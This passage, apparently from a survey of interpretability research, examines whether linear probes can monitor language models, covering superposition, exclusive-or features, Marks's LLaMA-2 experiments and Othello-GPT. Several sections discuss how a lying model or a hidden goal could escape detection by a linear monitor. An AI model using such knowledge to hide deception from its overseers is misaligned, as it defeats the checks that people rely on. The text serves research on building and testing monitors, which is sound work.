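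Jiang and colleagues prove this only in the limit of endless training, and only for a subproblem with two contexts that determine one concept and nothing else. If training also changes the context vectors, the proof requires them to start with equal lengths and at right angles to each other. Their simulations of the fuller model, with three to seven concepts, gave average cosine similarities between 0.97 and 1.00, where 1 means that two vectors point the same way. In Meta's LLaMA-2, matching concepts were better aligned than unrelated ones, but the similarities were lower than in the simulations.

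Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, provide the link to probes. They define a concept as linear in the output vectors if, for every pair of tokens that differ only in that concept, g(y₁) − g(y₀) is a positive multiple of a single vector v. Substituting this into the log-odds formula gives

ln[p(y₁ | x) / p(y₀ | x)] = α f(x)·v

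where the positive number α depends on the pair. So v works as a linear probe on the final activation. Park and colleagues found such vectors in LLaMA-2 for concepts including gender and English versus French, although, as Lee and colleagues note, not for the relation between a part and a whole.

If a model represents a fact but is about to state the opposite, v tracks the statement. Detecting the lie would require reading a separate representation of the fact, and these theorems don't guarantee that this representation is linear.

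### From the last layer to the middle layers

Lee and colleagues point out that both sets of results apply only to the activation just before the output layer, although researchers also cite them to justify linear methods at earlier layers. Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, similarly derive their results for representations that directly define a softmax distribution. In the modular-division experiment, the theorems might apply to the last activation inside the nonlinear output, but the probe read a different activation, so the experiment doesn't contradict them.

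But linear structure is often clearest in the middle layers, which the theorems don't cover. Lee and colleagues cite studies in which probing and steering for sentiment work best in those layers and less well towards the end of the network, while probes for dates and places stop improving about halfway through. A study of properties including truthfulness, sycophancy and refusal found that probing and steering both worked best at layer 15 of a 28-layer model. The survey treats the reason for this pattern as an open problem.

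One plausible explanation is that linear features take little computation to use. Since every layer reads the residual stream through linear maps, any later component can pick up a feature that lies along a direction. With a nonlinear code, each component that needs the feature might need extra neurons to decode it. Lee and colleagues mention a preference for easy retrieval as an early explanation, but call it largely speculative. Such a preference would favour linear codes more for features that many components share than for a feature that only one layer uses.

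### How a truth direction can form

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) examines how models come to encode truth linearly, a property that matters more for monitoring. The paper starts from the idea that false statements tend to occur together. In a collection of news articles with labelled events, the chance that two events from the same article were both certainly false was 0.09%, about twice what would be expected if they were independent. A model that detects one false statement can therefore better predict the next statement.

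They built a one-layer transformer to show how this could produce a truth direction. Its training sequences contain two subjects, each followed by an attribute, such as "The capital city of France", "Paris", "Churchill's nationality", "British". Either both attributes are correct or both are random. If the model works out which case applies, it can reduce its loss on the second attribute, by up to one bit if half the sequences are true.

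Attention adds a vector for the attribute the model predicts from the subject and subtracts a vector for the attribute that appears. It does much the same for the subject. In a true sequence, these contributions largely cancel, leaving a shorter activation. Layer normalisation in this model then divides the activation by its length, which increases the model's confidence in the second attribute.

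Ravfogel and colleagues prove that, without normalisation, no linear probe can separate true from false sequences at the first attribute. The equal-means theorem helps to explain why. The activation there is the sum of a part that depends on the subject and a part that depends on the attribute. Each subject and each attribute is equally common in true and false sequences, so the two classes have the same mean activation. This is a natural example of the symmetry that could make linear probes fail.

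With normalisation, a linear probe can provably separate the classes. Some components of the activation, such as the vector that marks the token's position, are the same in every sequence. Normalisation divides the activation by its length, which is shorter in true sequences, so these components become larger there and a linear probe can detect the difference. In this model, then, a nonlinear step makes truth linearly readable, whereas the architectural argument emphasises linear maps.

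The truth direction also depends on what the task requires. The networks first memorised the facts and only later learned to separate true from false. When all the training sequences were true and the model could learn where to attend, it quickly learned to attend only to the current token. The residual stream at later tokens then lacked the information needed to judge the first statement, so no probe there could have recovered it. "Truth" here means only the attribute that usually follows a subject in training, so a real model that learned the same way might represent a common misconception as true.

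### Frequency and usefulness

*Cross-Entropy Induces Linear Representations* (2026) explains more generally which features become linearly readable. When a model has to compress its information into few dimensions, next-token training favours directions that are both common in the data and useful for prediction. In the simplest case, the two factors multiply. In the paper's tests on synthetic data, trained transformers and pretrained language models, the directions the theory picks out were the most linearly readable.

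If this is right, the pressure towards linear codes is weakest for properties that are rare or help little with prediction. That could be a problem for monitoring, because a hidden goal might be important to a developer but have almost no effect on the next token in most of the training text. Training might then leave the information out or keep it in a form that is harder to read, and we can't tell which from the theory alone.

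In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo and colleagues (2025) found that linear representations of factual relations form once the terms involved reach certain frequencies in the training data, whenever in training that happens. According to Lee and colleagues, the relation between a country and its capital has such a representation, while the less frequent relation between a company and its CEO does not. The test for a linear representation here is whether a single linear map can turn the model's representation of a subject into its representation of the related object. A relation can fail this test even if a linear probe could check whether a particular statement about a CEO is true.

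## Superposition and interference between features

A language model probably has to represent many more features than its residual stream has dimensions. If every feature has a direction, the model must store some features in overlapping directions, which researchers call superposition. A probe for one feature will then also pick up others, so linear probes could be unreliable even if the strong version of the linear representation hypothesis were true.

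### What a probe reads when directions overlap

Suppose an activation is the sum

h = x₁v₁ + x₂v₂ + … + x_m v_m

where xᵢ is the strength of feature i on the current input (zero if the feature is absent) and vᵢ is its direction, a vector of length 1. There is some direct evidence that activations add up in this way. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, took an image network's activations for a picture of an elephant and a picture of a pink ball. Their sum was close to the activation for a picture of both. Ten further examples also beat a baseline, whereas adding the raw pixels did not.

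The simplest linear probe for feature i uses vᵢ itself as its weights. Since vᵢ·vᵢ = 1, it returns

vᵢ·h = xᵢ + Σ_{j≠i} xⱼ (vᵢ·vⱼ)

The interference is the sum over the other features. Inactive features add nothing to it, so it depends on how many features are active at once, and only indirectly on how many the network can store.

A space with d dimensions has at most d mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with d. The dot product of two random directions averages zero and has a variance of 1/d. If s other features are active at strength 1, these variances add up to s/d. *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition* (Vompa, 2026) derives the same figure for the interference.

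With 1,000 dimensions and 49 other active features, the standard deviation of the interference is √0.049, or about 0.22. The probe's score is roughly normally distributed around 1 if the feature is present at strength 1 and around 0 if it is absent. A threshold at 0.5 gives the wrong answer about 1.2% of the time. With 499 other active features, the standard deviation rises to about 0.71 and the error rate to 24%, while the AUROC falls from 0.999 to 0.84.

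This calculation assumes that the other active features change from one input to the next. If the same 49 were active every time, the interference would be constant, and the probe could cancel it with b.

A fitted probe can do better than this simple readout because it can use other weights. Suppose two features have the directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). Reading along (1, 0) returns x₁ + 0.6x₂. The weights (1, −0.75) return exactly x₁, because their dot product with (0.6, 0.8) is 0.6 − 0.6 = 0. Garg and colleagues give a similar example and point out that a feature's probe has to be nearly orthogonal to the other features' directions, but the directions themselves can overlap a lot.

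When there are many more features than dimensions, a probe can't be orthogonal to every other feature's direction, so fitting it helps most when a few features cause most of the interference. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the opposite case, where the features are uncorrelated, vary equally and have directions spread as evenly as possible. With 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, the best linear readout has a tenth of the squared error of the simple readout, which uses the feature's own direction vᵢ as its weights. The best readout's weights are vᵢ multiplied by 0.1, which shrinks the scores but keeps their ranking the same, so the AUROC doesn't improve.

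### Why sparse features make superposition worthwhile

The standard explanation of why networks store features in directions that interfere comes from *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022). The paper trained tiny networks to compress five features of different importance into two dimensions and then reconstruct them, using a ReLU to filter out interference. When most features were active on every input, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four features as two pairs pointing in opposite directions and dropped only the least important. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, with their directions forming a pentagon.

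An example from Shi and colleagues shows why sparsity matters. Two independent features, x₁ and x₂, must share one dimension, and each equals 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. If the network stores only x₁ and always outputs 0 for x₂, its expected squared error is p. It could instead store h = x₁ − x₂ and decode the features as ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). This fails only when both features are 1, because they cancel and the network outputs 0 for both. This method's expected squared error is therefore 2p², which is less than p when p < 1/2.

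At p = 0.01, sharing the dimension reduces the error from 0.01 to 0.0002. The error from dropping a feature depends on how often it occurs, while the error from sharing depends on how often both features occur together, which is much less often when features are sparse.

These toy networks were trained to reproduce a list of features, weighted by importance, which is quite different from predicting text. Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear what would generalise to real networks. The trade-off seems general enough to apply to language models in some form, but the toy results don't show how densely a language model packs its features.

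### Linear storage with a nonlinear decoder

Superposition makes the earlier distinction between linear representation and linear accessibility important. With more features than dimensions, infinitely many lists of strengths produce the same h, so no linear map can recover every possible list. If only a few features are active, recovery is often still possible using methods from compressed sensing, a branch of mathematics. One method chooses, among all the lists that produce h, the one with the smallest total |x₁| + |x₂| + … + |x_m|.

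Suppose three features have unit directions in a plane at 120° to each other, so v₁ + v₂ + v₃ = 0. If only the first feature is active, with activation 1, then h = v₁. The activations that could produce this h are (1 + c, c, c) for any number c. The sum of their absolute values, |1 + c| + 2|c|, is smallest at c = 0, which gives the correct activations, (1, 0, 0).

If the first two features are both active, h = v₁ + v₂ = −v₃, and the method wrongly returns (0, 0, −1). Requiring strengths to be nonnegative would fix this. If all three are equally active, h is zero, just as it is when none of them is active, so no decoder can tell these two cases apart.

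This method is nonlinear because which features it treats as active depends on h. With suitable directions, it recovers the strengths exactly for every input with at most k active features if d is at least some constant times k log(m/k). Random directions are suitable with high probability.

*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of superposition. A feature is in linear superposition if a linear readout recovers its strength to within a chosen tolerance, and in nonlinear superposition if only a nonlinear decoder does. The two features stored as x₁ − x₂ are in nonlinear superposition when they are sparse. The best linear readout explains only half the variance of x₁, however small p is, while the ReLU decoder explains nearly all of it.

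A feature in nonlinear superposition can still be easy for a linear probe to detect. A monitor usually only has to detect whether the feature is present, which is easier than recovering its strength. In this example, "h is above 0.5" is a linear probe for the first feature. Like the ReLU decoder, it is wrong only when both features are present, and at p = 0.01 its AUROC is 0.995. The linear readout explains so little variance because it has to give h = −1 a lower value than h = 0, although x₁ is almost always zero in both cases. The threshold at 0.5 treats both cases the same.

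### How many active features a linear probe can tolerate

Two results from 2026 differ considerably because they use different criteria. Garg and colleagues require linear readouts to recover all m features on every input with at most k active features. They prove that on the order of k² log m dimensions are enough and that about (k²/log k) log(m/k) are necessary. The lower bound also holds for binary features when each probe only has to put its feature on the right side of a threshold, provided k is less than √m. The required width therefore grows almost quadratically with k, whereas in compressed sensing it grows linearly.

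*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a million features, 100 of them active. A nonlinear decoder would need about 920 dimensions, and a linear one about 20,000. A typical residual stream has 4,096, which is between the two. Both estimates are rough because they set the unknown constants in the formulas to one.

The lower bound applies even if someone designs the directions and the probes together. But it counts a design as a failure if a single probe gets a single combination of features wrong. Vompa asks only for success with high probability. Vompa assumes that the directions are independent and uniformly random, that the set of active features is chosen without regard to them, and that no strength exceeds 1. Without other noise, the simple readout then gets every strength right to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

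d ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2m/δ)

The required width is now proportional to k. With 4,096 dimensions, a million features, ε = 0.5 and δ = 1%, the formula allows 26 active features. A monitor for one property only needs that property's readout to be accurate. For a single feature, Vompa bounds the chance of an error larger than ε by 2exp(−dε²/2k), which allows 96 active features at the same 1% failure rate. Both numbers are conservative because the formulas are upper bounds on the failure rate.

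The two results are compatible, because most combinations of features can be readable even if a few are not. Vompa's version seems closer to a monitor's situation under ordinary training, where nothing selects for combinations that make a probe fail. However, the directions in a trained network are not random, and Vompa calls the connection to language models speculative.

The lower bound also applies to neurons in the next layer. Garg and colleagues show that it still holds when a readout adds a constant to a linear function and then applies an increasing function such as ReLU, which is what a neuron computes. So if a single neuron can separate inputs with a feature from inputs without it, a linear probe can too.

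Groups of neurons working over several layers could recover features that a linear readout cannot. Vompa cites a proof that transformers can implement an iterative nonlinear decoder, and concludes that language models could pack features more densely than a linear readout can handle. The proof concerns what transformers can represent, and we would need further evidence to show that ordinary training produces models that rely on such a decoder.

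### New combinations of features

Some features occur together in real text much more often than others, and training can exploit this. Prieto and colleagues trained a small network to compress records of which of 10,000 common words appeared in each Wikipedia passage. When the compression was strong or the training penalised large weights, related words ended up with similar directions. "December" then raised the readout for "Christmas", which is usually helpful. A passage about Christmas in July, an example Vompa uses, would lack the boost from "December".

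A probe that works well on familiar combinations of features could fail on new ones. Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested this on synthetic data, where they knew the true features. They randomly mixed sparse features into fewer dimensions, then trained probes to detect whether the first feature's strength was above 0.5. The features active alongside the first one always came from one half of the feature list in the training data and from the other half in the test data.

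The linear probe classified 83% of the new combinations correctly, compared with about half for guessing. Sparse coding, which solves a compressed-sensing problem for each activation separately, reached 92% with directions learned from the data and about 97% with the true directions. The 92% applies to problems with up to 500 features. With many more, sparse coding learned poor directions and did worse than the linear probe.

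The 97% shows that a nonlinear decoder could recover the information, but not that every linear probe would fail on the new combinations. In the training data, features from one half of the list were more common when the first feature was active so, as with ambiguous labels, a probe could reduce its loss by also reading those features. A probe trained on both kinds of combination would benefit less from relying on the wrong features and might close part of the gap.

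Barin-Pacela and colleagues also compared the two methods on activations from Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. Over eight text-classification tasks, linear probes averaged 95.6% and sparse coding 95.8%. This small difference suggests that interference does little harm to linear probes on ordinary classification tasks. These tasks did not involve new combinations, and they note that no public benchmark withholds known combinations of concepts in natural text. The failure on new combinations has so far been shown only on synthetic data, but it is plausible enough that developers should test for it.

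### What superposition can hide

Superposition alone doesn't normally make a feature undetectable by linear probes. Suppose a feature is either absent or present at strength 1, and is independent of the others. The rest of the activation then has the same average whether or not the feature is present, so the average activations with and without it differ by exactly the feature's direction, vᵢ. A linear probe trained with enough labels will therefore do better than guessing, however many other features the network stores. If the feature is correlated with others, their directions also contribute to the difference, but they would cancel vᵢ exactly only by coincidence.

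Superposition adds noise to a linear probe's output, with a standard deviation that grows with the square root of the number of active features. This noise isn't specific to any property, so a lie detector picks up interference from whatever else the text is about, and a detector for French text would too. More labels can bring a probe closer to the best linear probe, but they can't remove the noise that even the best linear probe has.

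Averaging the probe's scores over more tokens may help. If a lie lasted for 25 tokens while the other active features changed completely from token to token, averaging would cut the standard deviation of the noise by a factor of five, from 0.71 to 0.14 in the example with 499 other features. Neighbouring tokens share many features, so the real gain would be smaller.

Weak features are the hardest to detect in this noise. In the example with 49 other active features, a feature with strength 0.2 instead of 1 is slightly smaller than one standard deviation of the interference. Even with the threshold lowered to 0.1, the simple readout is wrong about a third of the time.

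Rare features are hard to detect reliably even at full strength. If a feature is present on one token in 10,000, an error rate of 1.2% means about 120 false alarms for every correct detection, despite the AUROC of 0.999. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 1 would remove nearly all the false alarms but also miss half the real cases. The developer also has few positive examples of a rare feature to fit a probe on.

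Training may also fail to store such a feature properly. The toy networks dropped the least important features. Shi and colleagues point out that features that rarely occur together can be stored in opposite directions with little harm. When they do occur together, they can cancel. If they cancel completely, neither a probe nor later layers can recover the feature from that activation. This would not count as evasion, because the information is absent.

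The exception would be features packed so densely that linear probes perform poorly on them, even though the network can decode them over several layers. This would be close to nonlinear hiding, but the case for it is so far theoretical. It would also affect any feature packed in with many others.

All of this applies to properties that have their own direction in the sum. The exclusive-or of two features need not have one, although interference may create a weak one.

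## Features that are the exclusive-or of two others

The exclusive-or (XOR) of two properties is true when exactly one of them is true. Lying is roughly an XOR, because a model that represents the answer to a question as yes or no, and then says yes or no, is lying when the two disagree. If a network stores two properties as directions and simply adds them, no linear probe can detect their XOR, so XOR features are perhaps the most natural way for ordinary training to produce representations that evade linear probes. But a single nonlinear unit that takes both properties as input can make their XOR linearly detectable, and language models have many such units.

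### Why no line separates the corners of a square

Let a be 1 if the first property holds and 0 if it doesn't, define b the same way for the second property, and write a ⊕ b for their XOR. The four possible values of (a, b) are the corners of a square. The XOR is true at (1, 0) and (0, 1) and false at (0, 0) and (1, 1), so each class occupies two opposite corners.

No linear probe can classify all four corners correctly. Suppose the score w₁a + w₂b + c were positive at both true corners and negative at both false ones. The scores at the true corners add up to (w₁ + c) + (w₂ + c) = w₁ + w₂ + 2c, which would have to be positive. The scores at the false corners add up to c + (w₁ + w₂ + c), which is the same number but would have to be negative. A linear probe can get at most three of the four corners right, for example by testing whether at least one of the properties holds.

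The class means also coincide. The two diagonals of a square cross at their midpoints, so if the two corners within each class are equally common, both classes average (½, ½). The same is true inside a network. If the activation is

h = h₀ + a u + b v

for some directions u and v, the four combinations form a parallelogram and both classes average h₀ + (u + v)/2. By the equal-means theorem, no linear probe then beats a constant guess under any convex loss, however many labels the developer has. The two classes don't have to be the same size. But if 90% of the true cases were (1, 0), the means would differ, and a probe could do fairly well by reading a and b separately. It would then depend on a correlation that might not hold in other data.

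Lee and Kondor embedded two binary properties in 64 dimensions and tested whether probes could detect when the two were equal, which is the XOR with its labels swapped. A linear probe reached an accuracy of 0.501, while a quadratic probe, which can also use products of pairs of entries, reached 1.000.

### How one nonlinear unit exposes an XOR

For properties that are 0 or 1,

a ⊕ b = a + b − 2ab

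and a single ReLU neuron can compute the product, since ab = ReLU(a + b − 1).

| a | b | m = ReLU(a + b − 1) | a + b − 2m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

If the layer writes m to the residual stream, a linear probe with weights (1, 1, −2) on (a, b, m) reads the XOR perfectly. The neuron lifts one corner of the square out of the plane. The true class now averages (½, ½, 0) and the false class (½, ½, ½), so the means are no longer equal. A linear probe can read 14 of the 16 yes-or-no functions of two binary properties from a and b alone, and adding m lets it read the other two, XOR and its opposite.

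The neuron doesn't have to compute exactly ab. Any function of two binary properties has the form

m = m₀ + αa + βb + κab

and a probe can subtract the first three terms to recover ab whenever κ is not zero. So the XOR becomes linearly decodable as soon as any part of the activation responds to a slightly differently when b is true.

The accuracy of the readout above depends on the size of κ. Suppose the activation contains a, b and κab as separate coordinates, each with independent noise that has a standard deviation of 0.05. With κ = 1, the readout is almost never wrong. With κ = 0.2, the third weight has to grow from −2 to −10, which amplifies the noise, and the readout is wrong about 16% of the time, although a probe for a alone would still be almost perfect.

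Lee and Kondor also tested a case in which no unit had received both properties as input. A subject and a verb agree if both are singular or both are plural. Lee and Kondor paired subjects and verbs from different sentences, so the language models had never processed the two words together. They trained linear probes on each word, then combined the probes' scores. In three small models, a linear combination detected agreement with an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.76. A combination that could also multiply two weighted sums of the scores reached 0.90 to 0.96.

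### Marks's experiments on LLaMA-2-13B

In January 2024, the researcher Sam Marks tested the claim that whenever a language model linearly represents two features, it also linearly represents their XOR, even if it has no apparent use for it. Marks expected to refute the claim, which grew out of a remark by Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind. Shah had not meant the remark to cover every pair of features.

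The test used statements such as "The city of Calgary is in Canada" and their negations. Marks put "Alice:" in front of half of them and "Bob:" in front of the rest, then recorded LLaMA-2-13B's layer 14 activations at the final full stop. A linear probe could tell almost perfectly whether exactly one of "the speaker is Alice" and "the sentence contains 'not'" was true, although the model has no obvious reason to compute this XOR. Linear probes also recovered the XOR in variations of the test, including one where random text ended in "true" or "false" followed by "banana" or "shed".

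Marks also subtracted the average activation of the negated statements from each negated statement, and likewise for the non-negated statements. This equalises the means of the two groups, so a linear probe can no longer detect negation. Linear probes could still read the XOR of the name and the negation, which requires an interaction in the formula above. If the model had represented "Alice" the same way in both kinds of sentence, the centred activations would have contained only the name, and the probes could not have read the XOR.

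An experiment by Marks suggests that probes can read XORs because of something the model learned, rather than because any large network, even a random one, mixes its inputs enough to make XORs readable. Marks shuffled the weights within each parameter of the model, which destroys what it learned but keeps the overall statistics of the weights. Probes could still read the name and the negation, but the probe for their XOR did no better than 75%, the most that a line can achieve on four equally common corners.

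Some probes in these experiments scored well below 50%, which should not happen even when the property is absent. Commenters questioned this, and Marks traced it to the way the data had been split, which made any accidental pattern in the training data reverse in the test data. For example, if the full dataset has five true and five false statements about India, and all five true ones and three false ones land in the training set, the test set has only two false ones. A probe that has learned to associate India with truth then gets both wrong.

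Marks reran the experiment on 10,000 inputs made from random text, and the impossible scores disappeared. But the rerun was a weak test of the shuffled model, because probes on that model now also had trouble identifying the word "true" or "false", one of the two features combined in the XOR. Small accidental imbalances can't explain near-perfect accuracy on held-out statements, so the flaw doesn't seriously threaten the main result.

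An attempt to replicate the result on another model, combining the names with the sentiment of 100,000 Amazon reviews, was less successful. Probes for the two individual features exceeded 90% accuracy, but the XOR probe reached only about 75% at its best layer. This is hard to interpret. A linear classifier can reach 75% without any XOR direction, but logistic regression normally wouldn't find that classifier if the features were balanced and purely additive, because its best solution would be a constant guess. There may therefore have been a weak interaction between the features. Either way, the strongest form of the claim doesn't seem to hold for every model and every pair of features.

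### By-product or useful computation

Shah divided the possible explanations into two groups. In one, XORs become readable as a by-product of other things the network does. In the other, the network computes them because they help it predict text.

A by-product could arise in several ways. A model might have a feature for a famous person that is active only when both the first name and the surname are present. This feature is an AND of the two names, so it also makes their XOR readable. Marks thought the most likely explanation was that many useful features each correlate slightly with some combination of a and b, and that a probe adds up these weak signals. One commenter suggested interference instead. An attention head that helps to write both features may write a little less of one when it is also writing the other. The representation of a then depends slightly on b, which is enough to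 satisfy the formula.

The useful-computation explanation works best for negation. A statement's truth is the XOR of whether it contains "not" and whether the underlying claim is true, so combining negation with other features helps a model evaluate such statements. The explanation is much less convincing for "true" and "banana". In a variant of it, early layers compute many combinations because later layers might use any of them. Shah expected both explanations to be partly right, which seems the most reasonable view because neither covers all of Marks's cases.

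A later toy experiment makes the by-product explanation more plausible. Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained a network with one layer of 1,000 ReLU neurons to compute the AND of all 4,950 pairs of 100 inputs, only three of which were active at a time. Every neuron read every input with one of two weights, apparently chosen at random, and contributed to every output, so the network had no separate circuit for each pair.

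For any two inputs, the neurons fall into four groups by which of the two weights they give each input. The groups respond differently to the four combinations of inputs, so a weighted sum of their responses can reproduce any yes-or-no function of the two inputs, including XOR. A similar pattern appeared when Newgas froze the first layer at random weights and trained only the readout.

Newgas's inputs were clean and sparse, and the random layer was very wide, which may explain why the XOR was readable there but not in Marks's shuffled model. In another commenter's test, random layers made XORs readable only if the input contained many copies of each feature. Random mixing can therefore produce readable XORs, depending on the layer's width and on the noise and redundancy in its input, but LLaMA-2-13B's architecture alone doesn't appear to be enough.

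### Whether XOR directions harm other probes

If XORs are readable, a monitor could instead fail by learning the wrong feature. Suppose a developer trains a probe for a, using only data where b is false. Because a and a ⊕ b are identical on these data, the probe could learn either one. If it learns a ⊕ b, it will give the wrong answer when b is true, because the two features are then opposites.

Marks worked out the simplest case, where the directions for a and a ⊕ b are perpendicular and equally strong, with true coded as +1 and false as −1. If b is false throughout the training data, a ⊕ b always equals a, so logistic regression weights the two directions equally and a probe for a scores +2 or −2. When b is true, the two contributions cancel and the score is always 0, which makes the probe useless. Since b could be any feature that happened to be constant in the training data, linear probes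 should almost never work on new kinds of text, but in practice they often do.

Shah answered that basic features are stronger than their XORs. If the XOR direction is r times as strong as the direction for a, and the probe weights each direction in proportion to its strength, a positive example scores 1 + r² in training and 1 − r² when b is true. With r = 0.5, the scores are 1.25 and 0.75, so the probe still classifies every example correctly, but with a smaller margin. With r = 0.2, the difference is barely noticeable.

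Marks's data support this. The name and the negation were visible among the first three principal components (the directions along which the activations vary most), while their XOR appeared only from about the sixth. Truth probes trained on Alice's statements also worked on Bob's. Probes trained on plain statements worked less well on negated ones, as we would expect if combinations with negation are stronger because they are useful.

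Newgas gives a reason why probes would favour basic features over their XORs. In the paper's worked example, the readout weights for an XOR are about 2.4 times as large overall as those for one of its inputs, so the usual penalty on large weights favours the input. The penalty helps a probe for a basic feature generalise, but it makes a probe for the XOR harder to fit.

Shah and Marks still disagreed about how new the problem was. Shah regarded it as an ordinary spurious correlation between a and a ⊕ b. Marks replied that developers can collect varied data to break correlations between a few known features, but not for every logical combination of every feature. With N features there are about 2ᴺ multi-way XORs. Shah expected accidental XORs to weaken quickly as they involve more features, which would make most of them harmless. The success of ordinary probes suggests that Shah was mostly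 right, although the transfer to negated statements shows that the effect can matter for particular pairs of features.

### Random features and weight decay

Kutluozen and colleagues' result on random features generalizes the by-product explanation, because it covers almost any smooth function of the input. An XOR of two cleanly separated properties is such a function, so in the limit of infinite width, a linear probe with enough labels could detect any such XOR.

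The theorem doesn't give the width needed for a given function. In the paper's tests on drawn scenes of people and animals, linear probes on DINOv3, a vision model with 768-dimensional activations, explained 88% of the variance in the objects' positions. Probes on an untrained copy explained 66% with a suitable penalty on their weights. So random features of realistic width carry a lot of linearly readable information, but training adds more.

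A second experiment tested how training affects the strength of a readable feature. Kutluozen and colleagues trained small networks to report two hidden quantities, with or without weight decay, a penalty that shrinks the weights. With 1,024 units, a linear probe recovered both quantities perfectly in either case. Weight decay made a difference when they instead predicted the activations from the two quantities. The quantities explained 99.35% of the variance with weight decay, 78.41% without it, and only about 20% in a random network.

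The likely reason is that reading a weak direction takes large weights, which weight decay penalises. Weight decay therefore pushes the features that the output needs into the strongest directions. It does not strengthen the direction of an XOR that is only a by-product, because no later layer has to read it. This fits the weak XOR directions in LLaMA-2-13B, although the experiment did not involve XORs or language. A monitor for such a feature would need many labelled examples and a light penalty on its own weights.

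### The colour of a piece in Othello

The Othello network mentioned earlier shows that an XOR can also evade linear probes. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. The network learned to predict each move from the previous moves alone. Its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, so it presumably represented the state of the board.

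Li and colleagues then trained probes to tell whether each square was black, white or empty. The best linear probe misclassified 20.4% of squares on the trained network, not much better than the 26.7% on a randomly initialised one. A probe that was itself a small neural network misclassified only 1.7% on the trained network, but about 25% on the random one. Li and colleagues concluded that the trained network represented the board nonlinearly.

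In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that the model linearly represents whose piece is on each square. Linear probes for "black", "white" or "empty" classified at most 75.0% of squares correctly, while probes for "mine" (the player about to move), "yours" or "empty" classified between 90.9% and 99.6% correctly, depending on the layer. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports almost the same range for the second kind of probe, from 90.8% to 99.5%.

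With 75% accuracy, the linear probes seem to have detected which squares were occupied, but little or nothing about colour. About 53% of squares in Li and colleagues' data were empty, so a probe that always recognised empty squares and guessed the colour of the rest would be right about 53% + 47%/2 = 76.5% of the time.

In Othello, a piece's colour is the XOR of whose piece it is and whose turn it is. A piece is black if it is mine and black is to move, or if it is yours and white is to move. In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda suspected that the network represented "mine" and "black is to move" along separate directions, and that the nonlinear probe had read these two features and computed their XOR. The first clue was a neuron that responded to one pattern of colours on odd moves and to the reversed pattern on even moves. Linear probes trained only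 on odd moves, or only on even moves, were almost perfect on those moves, and they worked reasonably well on the other half once Nanda flipped their output.

The network also uses the relative code. Nanda and colleagues changed a piece from "yours" to "mine" by adding a vector to the activations, then compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. Adding the vector reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10. Li and colleagues used a more complicated method, editing the activations through the nonlinear probe, and got an average of 0.12 errors.

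Here, ordinary training did produce a representation containing information that newly trained linear probes cannot read. The case is mild, because a developer can recover the colour by taking into account whose turn it is. Nanda and colleagues conclude that researchers can project their preconceptions onto a model, since black and white are natural categories for a person watching the game but not for a network that plays both sides.

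It also counts against the claim that XORs of arbitrary features are always readable. The network had eight layers of nonlinear units with access to both features, yet even the best linear probe for black, white or empty was wrong about roughly 20% of squares. Symmetry may explain this. The rules are the same for both players, so swapping the colours of all the pieces and the player to move doesn't change the legal moves. Treating "mine" differently on black's turn therefore wouldn't help the network predict legal moves, which would keep κ close to zero. Most pairs of features in language don't have such a symmetry. For example, a name and a negation can each change what is likely to come next in a sentence, and their combined effect will rarely be just the sum of their separate effects.

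### When an XOR would hide something from a monitor

Linear probes can miss the XOR of two features only while the network represents one feature in nearly the same way whatever the value of the other. For lying, this means that the model would have to represent the true answer in the same way whether it is about to state or deny that answer. This could happen in a layer that has just retrieved the answer. It seems less likely later on, because a lie usually affects more than one word. If the model makes the rest of its reply consistent with the lie, some of its units have to respond to the mismatch between the true answer and the stated one, and a linear probe could then detect that mismatch.

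A developer who knows which two features make up the XOR can also avoid the problem. If linear probes can detect both a and b, the product of their scores reveals the XOR, even if the network never computed it. Lee and Kondor tried this on a safety property they call policy mismatch, in which a model complies with a harmful request or refuses a harmless one. This is the XOR of whether the prompt is risky and whether the model refuses. A linear combination of the two scores reached an AUROC of 0.906, and adding their product raised it to 0.976. The linear combination would have scored near 0.5 if both scores were clean and the four combinations of risk and refusal were equally common, so the combinations were probably not equally common.

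Finding an exclusive-or is harder if the developer doesn't know which two features to multiply. With 1,000 candidate features there are 499,500 pairs. A quadratic probe could search all products of activation entries, but with 4,096 dimensions it has about 8.4 million coefficients. Overfitting was already a problem in the agreement test, which used only 60 scores. An unrestricted quadratic probe fitted the training data almost perfectly, but its AUROC on new data was 7 to 13 points lower than that of the probe with a single product. A developer with a few hundred labelled lies could not realistically rely on such a search. The developer could instead split the data by features that might matter, such as who is asking or which answer the model gives, and fit a separate linear probe to each part. This would need fewer labels and would have revealed the colours in Othello.

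## Circles, curves and other nonlinear encodings

The four corners of the XOR square lie on a circle, with true and false alternating around it. Language models also represent some real concepts as circles, and researchers have found spirals, longer curves and stranger codes in networks that nobody trained against a probe. People often cite these shapes as exceptions to the linear representation hypothesis. For monitoring, the shape matters less than whether a linear probe can extract the particular information a developer wants.

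### Days of the week in a circle

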